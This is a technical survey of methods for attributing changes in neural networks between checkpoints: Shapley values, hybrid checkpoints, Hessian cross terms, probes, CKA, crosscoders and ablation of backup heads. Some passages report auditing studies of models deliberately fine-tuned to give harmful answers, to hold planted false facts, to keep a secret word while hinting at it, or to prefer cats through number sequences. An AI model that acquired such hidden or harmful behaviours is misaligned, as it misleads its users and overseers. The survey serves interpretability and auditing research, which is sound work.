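When changes interact, their separate effects don't sum to the total, yet people often still want to say how much of the total belongs to each part. The most common rule comes from the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how players who win something together should share it. One makes the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when its turn comes. In the ab network, a contributes 1 if it moves first and 3 if it moves second, an average of 2. The weight b contributes 2 or 4, an average of 3. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

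φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Equivalently, each part keeps its separate effect and takes an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. That gives 1 + 2/2 = 2 for a and 2 + 2/2 = 3 for b.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. The shares sum to the total (efficiency). A part that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing (null player). Two parts that are interchangeable in every combination get equal shares (symmetry). If one measure is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs (additivity). *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which divides a change in a model's performance among shifts in its data, also derives the property that swapping the start and the end only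 reverses the signs of the shares. For example, going from (2, 3) back to (1, 1) gives −2 and −3. Testing one change at a time lacks this property, since it gives 1 and 2 going forward but −3 and −4 going back.

These conditions make the division fair in a defined sense, but the division doesn't show how the network works. A different network, with f = 2a + 1.5b − 2.5, also goes from 1 to 6 when its weights move from (1, 1) to (2, 3), and its Shapley values are also 2 and 3. Yet its two updates are separable, while those of the multiplying network are not. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish a joint revision from separable updates, but the interaction term can.

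The shares also depend on the measure and the choice of parts. Measured by output, a and b get 40% and 60%. Measured by the logarithm, they get 39% and 61%, and with either pass mark they get half each. If the parts are s and d, they get 105% and −5%. A 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, which Arora and colleagues discuss, sets a more general limit. A method whose shares sum to the total and add across measures can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. Shapley values remain useful for deciding which parts to examine first or for keeping a consistent account of many changes, but a claim about mechanism needs the underlying tests.

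### Networks made from two checkpoints

To test combinations of changes that training made at once, researchers can build a hybrid checkpoint with some weights from an earlier checkpoint and the rest from a later one. In the example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) are the hybrids. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the same method to systems made of several mechanisms, replacing old mechanisms with new ones in every order, and proves that an unchanged mechanism gets no credit.

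Ji and colleagues used hybrids to explain changes in a component's sensitivity, meaning how fast the model's predictions change as the component's weights move in random directions. Sensitivity depends on the component's own weights, on the earlier layers that supply its input, and on the rest of the network, mostly the later layers that read its output. Each of these three groups of weights can come from either of two checkpoints, which gives eight combinations. They built all eight for 33 components at each of 27 pairs of successive checkpoints and computed the Shapley values.

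Where the sensitivity changed by more than 5%, the later group accounted for 44% of the attributed change, the earlier layers for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%. Sensitivity rose late in training. For a typical component, the earlier layers accounted for 108% of this rise and its own weights for −23%, meaning that its weights alone would have made it less sensitive. Someone who saw only the rise might have concluded that the component itself had learned something. Because the shares divide a change in sensitivity, they can't show which weights made the model better at completing brackets.

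The sum of the separate effects differed from the total by 38% of the attributed change, so swapping in one group at a time would not have been enough. Ji and colleagues explain that a hybrid of checkpoints 6,000 steps apart is a "mismatched" network, and that its loss can differ from a real checkpoint's by up to 0.2.

A broader objection is that training never produced these hybrids. In the earlier toy network, the two weights go from 2 and 3 to 6 and 1 while the output stays at 6. The hybrids have weights (6, 3) and (2, 1) and outputs of 18 and 2. The separate effects are +12 and −4, the interaction is −8, and the Shapley values are +8 and −8. The method therefore assigns large, opposite credits to two weight changes that together left the output unchanged. Reordering the hidden units would cause a similar problem, because a hybrid could connect an old layer to new units in the wrong order.

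Each hybrid is a real network, so running it shows what happens when those weights are combined. That is the right test for someone planning to transplant the weights, but it is less clear that it helps explain how training produced the change. Using checkpoints close together reduces the mismatch, since the weights have had less time to move apart.

### When changes are small

For small changes, calculus gives the interaction without any hybrids. Write θ for the weights, δ for the change in them, g for the gradient of the loss L, and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Each entry of H gives how fast the gradient of one weight changes as another weight moves. To second order,

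L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Now split δ into δ_A, which changes one component, and δ_B, which changes another. Expanding the last term gives

½ δ_AᵀHδ_A + ½ δ_BᵀHδ_B + δ_AᵀHδ_B

The gradient terms and the first two terms here belong to the separate effects, so they cancel when one computes the interaction. Only the cross term survives:

I(A, B) ≈ δ_AᵀHδ_B

In the ab network, the entry of H that links the two weights is 1, and the weights change by 1 and 2, so the cross term is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. This value is exact because ab has no higher-order terms.

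For changes of any size, Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, proves an exact version for ablations in two layers of a transformer. Let F(s, t) be the output when the first ablation is a fraction s complete and the second a fraction t. Then

I(A, B) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²F/∂s∂t ds dt

The interaction is the average, over all the partly ablated networks, of how much one ablation alters the effect of the other.

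The interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects as the changes get smaller. If the weights of the ab network move only a tenth as far, to (1.1, 1.2), the separate effects shrink tenfold and the interaction shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.02. The output rises by 0.32, so the interaction is 6% of the change, compared with 40% for the full move.

This holds only where the gradient isn't close to zero. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient terms vanish and the cross term is of the same order as the largest remaining terms. Fine-tuning often starts near such a point for the model's old skills, so small updates don't justify ignoring the cross term when measuring how much two updates damage those skills. Interactions also add up when there are many parts. If n parts each have an effect of size ε and each pair interacts by ε², the interactions total about nε/2 times the sum of the separate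 effects, so a thousand tiny changes can still interact strongly.

Large changes can interact even when the cross term is zero. Ji and colleagues construct a small model in which two components have no cross term at the trained weights, but their outputs are multiplied together in the answer. Removing either one alone changes the predictions by 0.43 on a standard measure of divergence. If the multiplicative link has a strength of 3, removing both changes the predictions by 2.3 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

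The second-order formula became less accurate as changes grew larger when Ji and colleagues tested it on a real language model, Pythia-1B. They moved single components in random directions and compared the average change in predictions with the formula. When the moves were 2.5% of the weights' typical size, the formula was typically off by 0.04%. At 20% it was off by 2.5%, and at 40% by nearly 10%. These figures may not carry over to training, which moves many components at once and not in random directions.

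The weights alone also don't provide a useful guarantee yet. Khemais derived a limit on how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one earlier token, which is part of what is needed to bound the interaction between layers. Checks on a model with 1.5 billion weights found no violations, but the version of the limit that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times too large. For now, researchers have to measure the interaction in a language model, as several have done.

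### Credit along the path that training took

The objection to hybrids disappears if credit follows the networks that training did produce. At each moment, one multiplies the gradient for a weight by the tiny step that weight takes, and then adds up these products over the whole run:

credit of weight i = ∫ (∂f/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ

The credits sum to the total change, as Shapley values do, but they depend on the route. If a moves from 1 to 2 before b moves, a gets 1 and b gets 4. If b moves first, a gets 3 and b gets 2. If they move together along a straight line, a gets 2 and b gets 3, which are also their Shapley values.

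The straight-line version is called the Aumann–Shapley value. *SaturQ* (2026) uses it to divide the damage done by storing a network's numbers with fewer digits, moving every unit from its precise output to its rounded one at the same rate. A straight line between two checkpoints avoids abrupt swaps, but training rarely follows one, so the networks along the line are usually as hypothetical as the hybrids.

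Attribution can depend heavily on the route the weights actually took. For example, the weights of the ab network could both start at 1 and go around a rectangle: a rises to 2, b rises to 3, a returns to 1 and b returns to 1. The output changes by +1, +4, −3 and −2 along the four sides, so a ends with a credit of −2 and b with +2. Attribution between endpoints gives both weights zero, because they end where they started. The credits along the path reflect that a fell when b was large, which is true of the history but cannot be seen in the final network.

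A weight's path credit also doesn't predict the effect of undoing its change. When a moves first, its credit is 1, but resetting it after training changes the result by 3, because the change in b has made a more important. This is a reason to use path credit for questions about how training went, and endpoint tests for questions about what the trained network relies on.

Loss change allocation applies this idea to individual weights. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) also follows one real run, but credits training examples instead of weights. At each step it treats the examples in the batch as the players and estimates how each one's gradient changed the loss on a validation example. The second-order part of an example's credit includes a cross term with every other example in the batch, and each pair splits its cross term equally. The formula averages over every subset of the batch,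 but the second-order expansion contains no interactions among three or more examples, so the average reduces to a simple sum. Each step has to be small enough for this expansion to hold.

### Learning a single ordering

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids the exponential growth in computation by solving a narrower problem. It looks for a single ranking of the n parts such that keeping the top k parts, for any k, preserves a chosen behaviour as well as possible. These sets nest inside one another like Russian dolls, so there are n of them instead of 2ⁿ.

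Every part starts with a score of zero. At each step, the procedure draws a random number k and gives each part a setting α between 0 and 1, higher for higher scores, such that the settings sum to k. A part with α = 1 keeps its normal activity, a part with α = 0 takes its activity from a run on a contrasting input, and the rest get a blend. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to improve the behaviour. To attribute a change in weights, the same procedure blends two checkpoints:

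θ = θ_b + α(θ_s − θ_b)

After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a reweighted form of straight-line attribution. With further training, they can depend on how the parts behave in combination.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates how well methods find the parts of a model behind tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. After 5,000 training steps per task, it scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when different numbers of parts are kept. This preference can be stronger in a partial network than in the whole model, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the partial network reproduces the model's behavior faithfully. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that gives higher scores to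 small sets of parts that produce the right answer. Depending on the type of part, their method either beat a standard straight-line method on this measure or came close behind it.

A single ranking can fail when parts interact. Suppose one part alone restores 3 points, while two others restore nothing separately but 10 points together. The best single part is then not in the best pair, so no ranking can select both the best part and the best pair. This seems to have been rare on the benchmark. Arora and colleagues trained two older methods separately for each set size, without requiring the smaller sets to be contained in the larger ones. On average, 97% of the parts in a smaller set also appeared in the larger one for one method, and 90% for the other. The scores also aren't shares of credit, since adding 100 to all of them would leave the ranking and every result unchanged.

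In two Llama models, the method attributed one behaviour learned in fine-tuning to 1–2% of the weights. Resetting those weights to their earlier values removed the behaviour. In the larger model, the reset lowered the school mathematics score from 81% to 79.5% and the instruction-following score from 75% to 72%. Resetting the same number of weights chosen by a straight-line method lowered the instruction-following score to 48%. By these measures, the behaviour was largely separable from the model's other skills, at least under a division of the weights found by searching for such a separation.

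Other changes were harder to separate. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow data, such as French questions with German answers, and checked whether the new habit spread to other inputs, such as English questions. Restoring less than 1% of the weight change was enough to recover the trained habit, while recovering its spread usually took more. On some datasets, restoring less than 0.1% kept the habit and removed nearly all of the spread. But when they trained a model with 14 billion weights on misleading medical advice, bad answers to medical and to other questions appeared together as they restored more of the change. The ranking used to choose which weights to restore favoured those that reproduced the training data, so it could reveal a habit without its spread more easily than the spread without the habit.

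## What probes and feature comparisons show about a change

Measuring an interaction takes a separate run for every combination of changes. Comparing the network's internals before and after training takes less work. Such comparisons often show that something changed and roughly where, but they provide less evidence about whether the parts of the change depend on one another.

### How a probe works

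A linear probe predicts a property y from the activation vector h at one layer:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The researcher fits W and b to labelled examples while the network stays frozen. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction in activation space. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, and g turns the result into a probability. A simpler method uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the direction.

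A probe's score has to come from held-out examples, because a linear probe trained on 400 examples with 1,024 activations each can fit almost any labelling of those examples, including a random one. Two common scores are accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher reading than a random negative one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

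Held-out data don't rule out every shortcut, since a probe for parts of speech might learn which words are nouns without using anything the network computed about the sentence. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, in which each word gets a fixed random label and a second probe tries to learn those labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second's. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success may come from its capacity to memorise. They also advise running the probe on random representations, such as those of an untrained network. An untrained network still passes its input along in scrambled form, so some properties are readable before training.

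These controls matter in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a study of whether a direction that separates reasoning from memory survives further training. Nabi recorded the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, on 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, and tried to use them to tell the two groups apart.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
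| Activations, random labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| Activations, one direction | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Activations, full probe | 99.8% | 1.00 |

One direction does as well as a probe that uses all 1,024 activations. In an earlier version of the dataset, question length alone gave 96.5%, so Nabi matched the two groups of questions for length. But vocabulary alone still gives 96%. The direction may therefore separate mathematical wording from trivia wording, and Nabi claims only that it separates the two groups.

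### Readable but unused, or used but moved

A network can hold information that it never uses. If a layer's activity is (a, b) and the next layer reads only a, a probe can recover b perfectly although b has no effect on the output. To test for use, one can erase what the probe reads and see whether behaviour changes. For a probe with direction w, the erased activation is

h′ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

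Barez and colleagues call this amnesic probing. A drop in performance suggests that the network was using the information, provided the erasure didn't damage anything else. If performance stays the same, the network may still have been using the erased information, because another copy of it can take over, as in the earlier example of two weights that back each other up.

Further training can also make a probe fail without removing the information it was trained to read. Suppose a network represents "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (−1, 0), and a probe reads the first number. If training then moves the two to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe reads zero for both and can't tell them apart, but a new probe that reads the second number is always right. If the next layer's weights have rotated in the same way, the network's output hasn't changed. The two rotations are then an example of the matrices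 Q and Q⁻¹ that cancel out in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. When a probe fails, one therefore has to train a new probe before concluding that the information is gone.

Nabi found something similar in a public checkpoint of Qwen3-0.6B that had gone through reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. New probes still separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine between the old and new probe directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged only 0.45 across the layers. It was high in the first layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

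The old direction may still separate the groups better than a cosine of 0.45 suggests. Two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so 0.45 is a substantial overlap. About 45% of the new gap between the groups' averages lies along the old direction, which could be enough to tell the groups apart, but Nabi tested each direction only on its own checkpoint. Even within one checkpoint, the fitted direction and the difference of averages had a mean cosine of 0.85, though both classified almost perfectly.

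Nabi's measurements also can't show whether training rotated only this direction or the whole activation space. If the whole space rotated, every feature's direction would change together, but the network's behaviour could stay the same. Comparing directions one by one would then suggest a large change even though the network behaved as before.

### Scoring overall similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around rotation by comparing the relations among inputs. One runs the same inputs through both networks, puts the activations into tables X and Y with one row per input, and subtracts each column's average. The formula, as given in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), is

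CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as a cosine between two tables, each of which lists how alike every pair of inputs looks to one network. Rotating the activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves the score unchanged. The network whose "true" and "false" moved from the first number to the second gets a perfect 1.

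CKA can miss an important change because large activations dominate the score. Suppose a layer holds two independent features, one with values of ±10 and the other with values of ±1, and training replaces the smaller with a third, unrelated feature. CKA is then 0.9999, even if the smaller feature determined whether the model refuses a request. Whitened CKA, which first rescales all the features to the same size, gives 0.5.

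Wide networks can also look similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the similarity score for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. If the activations vary equally in all d directions, the score is about d/(n + d) for n inputs, or 0.72 for 1,024 dimensions and 400 inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates it further. They correct for this by shuffling which activation goes with which input, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, much of the evidence that large models converge on the same overall representation disappeared, though agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

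Shuffling checks whether two networks are related at all. Two checkpoints of one model nearly always are, so it is more useful to compare them with a third checkpoint that was trained differently.

### One dictionary for two models

CKA gives one number for each pair of layers. To find out which features changed, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. If two models each have their own dictionary, researchers have to work out which entries correspond. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) proposed learning a single dictionary for both models. They described the work as preliminary.

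For each input, their crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths f_j, most of them zero. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_tuned = Σ f_j d_j,tuned + b_tuned

Training minimises the two rebuilding errors plus a charge for active features:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

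A feature looks new if its base direction shrinks to almost nothing while its tuned direction stays long. Because each feature has two directions, a rotated feature needn't look new if it is active on the same inputs.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new. One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, its direction has a true length of 1 in the tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.4. Choosing the learned length d to minimise (true length − d)² + λd shortens each direction by λ/2, or 0.2, but not below zero. The learned length is then 0.8 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model, so the feature looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

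The other error is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature whose two directions each have length 1 incurs a penalty of 2, and two single-model features can represent the same concept with a penalty of 1 each. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a feature assigned only to the base model pointed in exactly the same direction as one assigned only to the tuned model.

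To catch both errors, they asked how large a multiple β of the supposedly new feature best fits each model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_j,tuned − h_base‖²

The ratio β_base/β_tuned is near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if both models have it equally. One can distinguish decoupling from shrinkage by computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, 3,176 features appeared new under the original crosscoder, but most failed this test. The BatchTopK version, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely avoided both decoupling and shrinkage.

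Even BatchTopK can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Barez and colleagues advise treating every apparently new feature as a hypothesis.

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss twice. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model and tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of the 102 than the standard design did, but usually also produced more false positives. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the features identified as exclusive tend to be active more often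 than shared ones and to mix several meanings, which often makes them hard to interpret.

### Ten deliberately altered models

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case for crosscoders, because the change may be too small to affect the rebuilding error much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models:

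‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary set aside for differences. Fewer of these features can be active at once than of the shared ones. The training text included answers written by each model, so it contained traces of the fine-tuning's effects.

They tried the method on ten models with one to nine billion weights. Six had become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice, two had learned false facts, one gave hints about the word "gold" while keeping it secret, and one had come to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three features that looked most specific to the tuned version and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.

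In most of the models, only the top feature had a consistent effect. One false fact was that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model denied this but agreed when the researchers steered it along the feature. With unrelated prompts, the same steering made it talk about baking. In the harmful models, the researchers found two features, one controlling harmful answers and the other controlling refusals. The preference for cats was harder to isolate. Steering made the original model express affection for animals in general, and it had a clear effect on the tuned model only when the prompt asked about preferences.

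By Kassem and colleagues' own criteria, Delta-Crosscoder found a working feature in all ten models. An earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on about four each. However, a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, did roughly as well. It needs no dictionary and reads the average difference between the two models' activations, the same kind of trace that had made a model write about cats when someone asked for a joke. Kassem and colleagues had a grader guess the purpose of each fine-tuning from Delta-Crosscoder's evidence, then compared the scores with the best published ones for the simpler method. The scores were similar except for the model fine-tuned to favor cats, where the simpler method did better. The Activation Difference Lens had the advantage of an AI agent that could question the model repeatedly.

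### Does a short list of features mean a modular change?

The method would tend to give a short list of features whatever change fine-tuning made, because it limits how many difference features can be active and the researchers looked at only the top three. Finding that one to three features account for a new behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the change was small and self-contained.

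A single feature can also represent many changes. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a hundred directions slightly, always together and in the same proportions. The total shift is then one fixed vector, which a dictionary can represent most sparsely with a single feature. A crosscoder would represent this change in the same way as a change along one isolated direction.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method for false alarms by comparing a model with an identical copy. The tuned direction's share of each feature's total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference. This is good evidence that the method doesn't report changes when nothing has changed. To show that it can detect a widespread change, they would have to plant one of known size and see whether the list gets longer.

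Steering shows that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning worked through that direction alone. Steering brought out harmful answers in the original model more strongly than reverse steering suppressed them in the harmful fine-tuned models. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harm, but the difference would also fit a change that lies partly outside that feature.

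Testing the part of the activations that a crosscoder can't reconstruct shows how much of a change its features miss. Minder and colleagues fed modified base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions were from normal. Replacing the part that the crosscoder could reconstruct with the chat model's version closed 59% of the gap over full responses. Replacing only the part it couldn't reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder's thousands of features therefore left out at least as much of the change as they captured.

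The separate effects add up to more than 118%, and replacing both parts closes the whole gap by definition, so the interaction is at least 18 points negative. This doesn't establish a joint revision, because the gap is measured in KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Two replacements that each covered half the distance would each close 75% of such a gap, even if their effects on the activations and on the model's raw scores added up exactly.

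To find out whether the harm feature and the refusal feature interact, one would also have to steer along both together.

### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that setting two good explanations side by side, one for each checkpoint, doesn't explain the change between them. They propose that an explanation of a change should take three inputs: the model before, the model after, and the intervention between them. It should use the same measurements for both models, connect the internal difference to a defined shift in behaviour, and make a prediction that an experiment can test.

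Their worked example is a model with half a billion weights that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts that describe emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They then measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the answer. When they looked only at the tuned model, "headache" stood out. Comparing the two models showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most, which suggests that the tuned model had learned to treat the word as a sign that the case was less serious.

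A comparison can also show which features training suppressed. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened. None of the eight was among the tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who studied only that model would probably have overlooked them.

Ciaperoni and colleagues computed CKA layer by layer to find where the change was. The two models matched in the early layers and differed most at the third-to-last. Rephrasing the prompts or repeating the fine-tuning gave almost the same profile. Since CKA can't show that a difference affects behaviour, they replaced the tuned model's activity at that layer with the original's, which raised the rate of urgent-care advice by 11.8 points. The same replacement at the third layer had no significant effect. The later layer is therefore a good place to intervene, but the change may have been made earlier, because activity so close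 to the output also carries the results of changes in earlier layers.

The localisation was less successful in three larger models, as they acknowledge. A few very large activations made CKA lowest at the last layer in all three, which is uninformative because replacing the last layer's activity trivially reproduces the original model's answers. Whitened CKA directly supplied a usable layer only in a Llama model, where it was lowest at layer 13 of 32. In one Qwen model, it was lowest at a layer where the replacement produced some garbled text, so they used the layer with the next-lowest score. In the other Qwen model, it was again lowest at the last layer, so they used the third-to-last, as in the small model.

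The study's most useful proposal for attributing causes is a placebo, another copy of the small model fine-tuned with the same settings on *correct* medical advice. The interval for the change in its rate of urgent-care recommendations is wide, from −4.3 to +18.3 points, but it excludes even the smallest fall consistent with the results for the model trained on bad advice. Restoring the original activity at the third-to-last layer also brought no significant improvement in the placebo model. These results make it unlikely that medical fine-tuning in general caused the drop in the bad-advice model.

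A placebo would help with the other comparisons too. If the model trained on correct advice also differed most from the original at the third-to-last layer, the CKA profile would reflect fine-tuning in general more than bad advice. Likewise, Nabi's directions might have rotated just as far under training unrelated to reasoning.

The choice of placebo determines which cause it can isolate. Correct medical advice isolates the wrongness of the advice but not the role of its subject. For that, one could add two more models, one trained on wrong advice about car repair and one on correct advice about it. If R is the rate of urgent-care recommendations, then

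R(medical, wrong) − R(medical, correct) − R(cars, wrong) + R(cars, correct)

is the interaction between the two causes. A value near zero would mean that wrong advice lowers the rate by about the same amount whatever its subject, while a clearly negative value would mean that it does more damage when it is medical.

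## What removing components shows, singly and together

Ablation tests which parts of a network its behaviour depends on by removing a component's output. This is a more direct test than comparing the network's features before and after training, which doesn't establish dependence. Most studies ablate one component at a time and rank the components by how much damage each removal causes. If several components can do the same job, this ranking can be badly wrong, and only removing them together will reveal the error.

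A hybrid checkpoint restores a component's earlier weights, while an ablation removes the component's output. An interaction between two ablations therefore shows that the present network relies on the two parts in combination, but not that the latest round of training changed them jointly.

### What takes the place of the missing output

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, sometimes with a separate average for each token position. Resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, chosen at random.

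Suppose a head outputs 10 on questions and 12 on statements, the two are equally common, and the network adds this number to a score. Zero ablation changes the score by 10 or 12 because it removes the head's constant contribution along with its information about the input. Mean ablation changes the score by 1 because it keeps the constant and removes the information. Resampling changes the score by 0 or 2, depending on the draw. It uses a value the head does produce, but half the time that value is wrong for the sentence.

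The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured effect of removing a component. Ji and colleagues tested this on all eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, measuring the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. On artificial strings of brackets, zeroing the heads' outputs halved the preference, from 3.56 to 1.78, while replacing them with their averages at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of what these heads supply on such strings therefore depends on position and hardly on which brackets came before. On brackets in natural text, the preference started at 13.16, and zeroing lowered it by 2.28 and averaging by 1.69, so the content mattered much more. The natural-text figures come from only 187 brackets, compared with 11,882 artificial ones.

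### Parts that cover for each other

In the earlier example f = a + b − ab, each part backs up the other. Suppose the parts are two attention heads, each of which can supply "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to be a cause. But if both heads are removed first, restoring either one brings the answer back, so each appears to be a cause.

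Restoring components one at a time can miss those that only work together. If the answer needs both of two heads, as in f = ab, restoring either one alone does not recover the answer, even though removing either one destroys it. Removal can miss redundant components, because if any one of three heads is enough, removing any two has no effect.

A backup may also be inactive until something fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a network whose output is

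q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main component works and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup. Multiplied out, this is the same formula as before. While q is 1, removing b changes nothing, and the gradient for b is zero as well. A component with no connection to the output would give identical readings. Gong and colleagues use the example to prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact network can always tell a backup from a bystander.

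### Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". The score is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", where a logit is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The score averages 2.57 over sentences of this form. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the behaviour to three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and identified eight backup heads.

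| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduced performance by almost twice the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive, so removing many heads at once doesn't by itself produce the excess. But random heads mostly have little effect on this task, so they are a fairly weak control.

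The excess arises between the two groups. Within each group, the individual effects add up to roughly the joint effect, or slightly more, so a researcher who tested only the three name movers would have concluded that they were separable. Removing the groups separately has effects of 0.28 and 0.30, but removing both has an effect of 1.30. The interaction is therefore 0.72, over half the total.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, conditional co-ablation measures how much a head's importance grows once the main heads are gone. Let S be the set of main heads, u a candidate, and z the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been removed. The score is

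growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z − z_u)

where E measures the size of a change across the model's whole output distribution. The first term is the effect of removing u after S, and the second is the effect of removing u alone. Before E is applied, the difference between the two effects equals the sum of every interaction that links u to members of S, including those among three or more heads. Two runs per candidate are enough to obtain this sum. With 141 candidates and three name movers, the method takes 283 runs, whereas measuring each pair separately would take 567 and would still miss the higher interactions. In exchange, the sum doesn't reveal which name mover a backup covers for, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

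The method scored a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone. It did equally well under mean and resampled ablation. Gong and colleagues also found other sets of three heads, at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage. When they removed those instead, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

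Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response keeps the answer intact. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their normal outputs so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by another 0.57.

About half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented backup group. The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 before the removal to 1.68 afterwards. The combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77, which favoured the wrong name, to +0.39.

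It is less clear how well the method works elsewhere, since only this circuit has a list of known backups. In twelve other tests on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the repair it carried, which they measured by freezing that head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12.

### A circuit followed through training

Those experiments used a finished model, so they can't show whether the overlap was there from early in training. Ji and colleagues followed a circuit through all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-1B, from the untrained network to step 143,000. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

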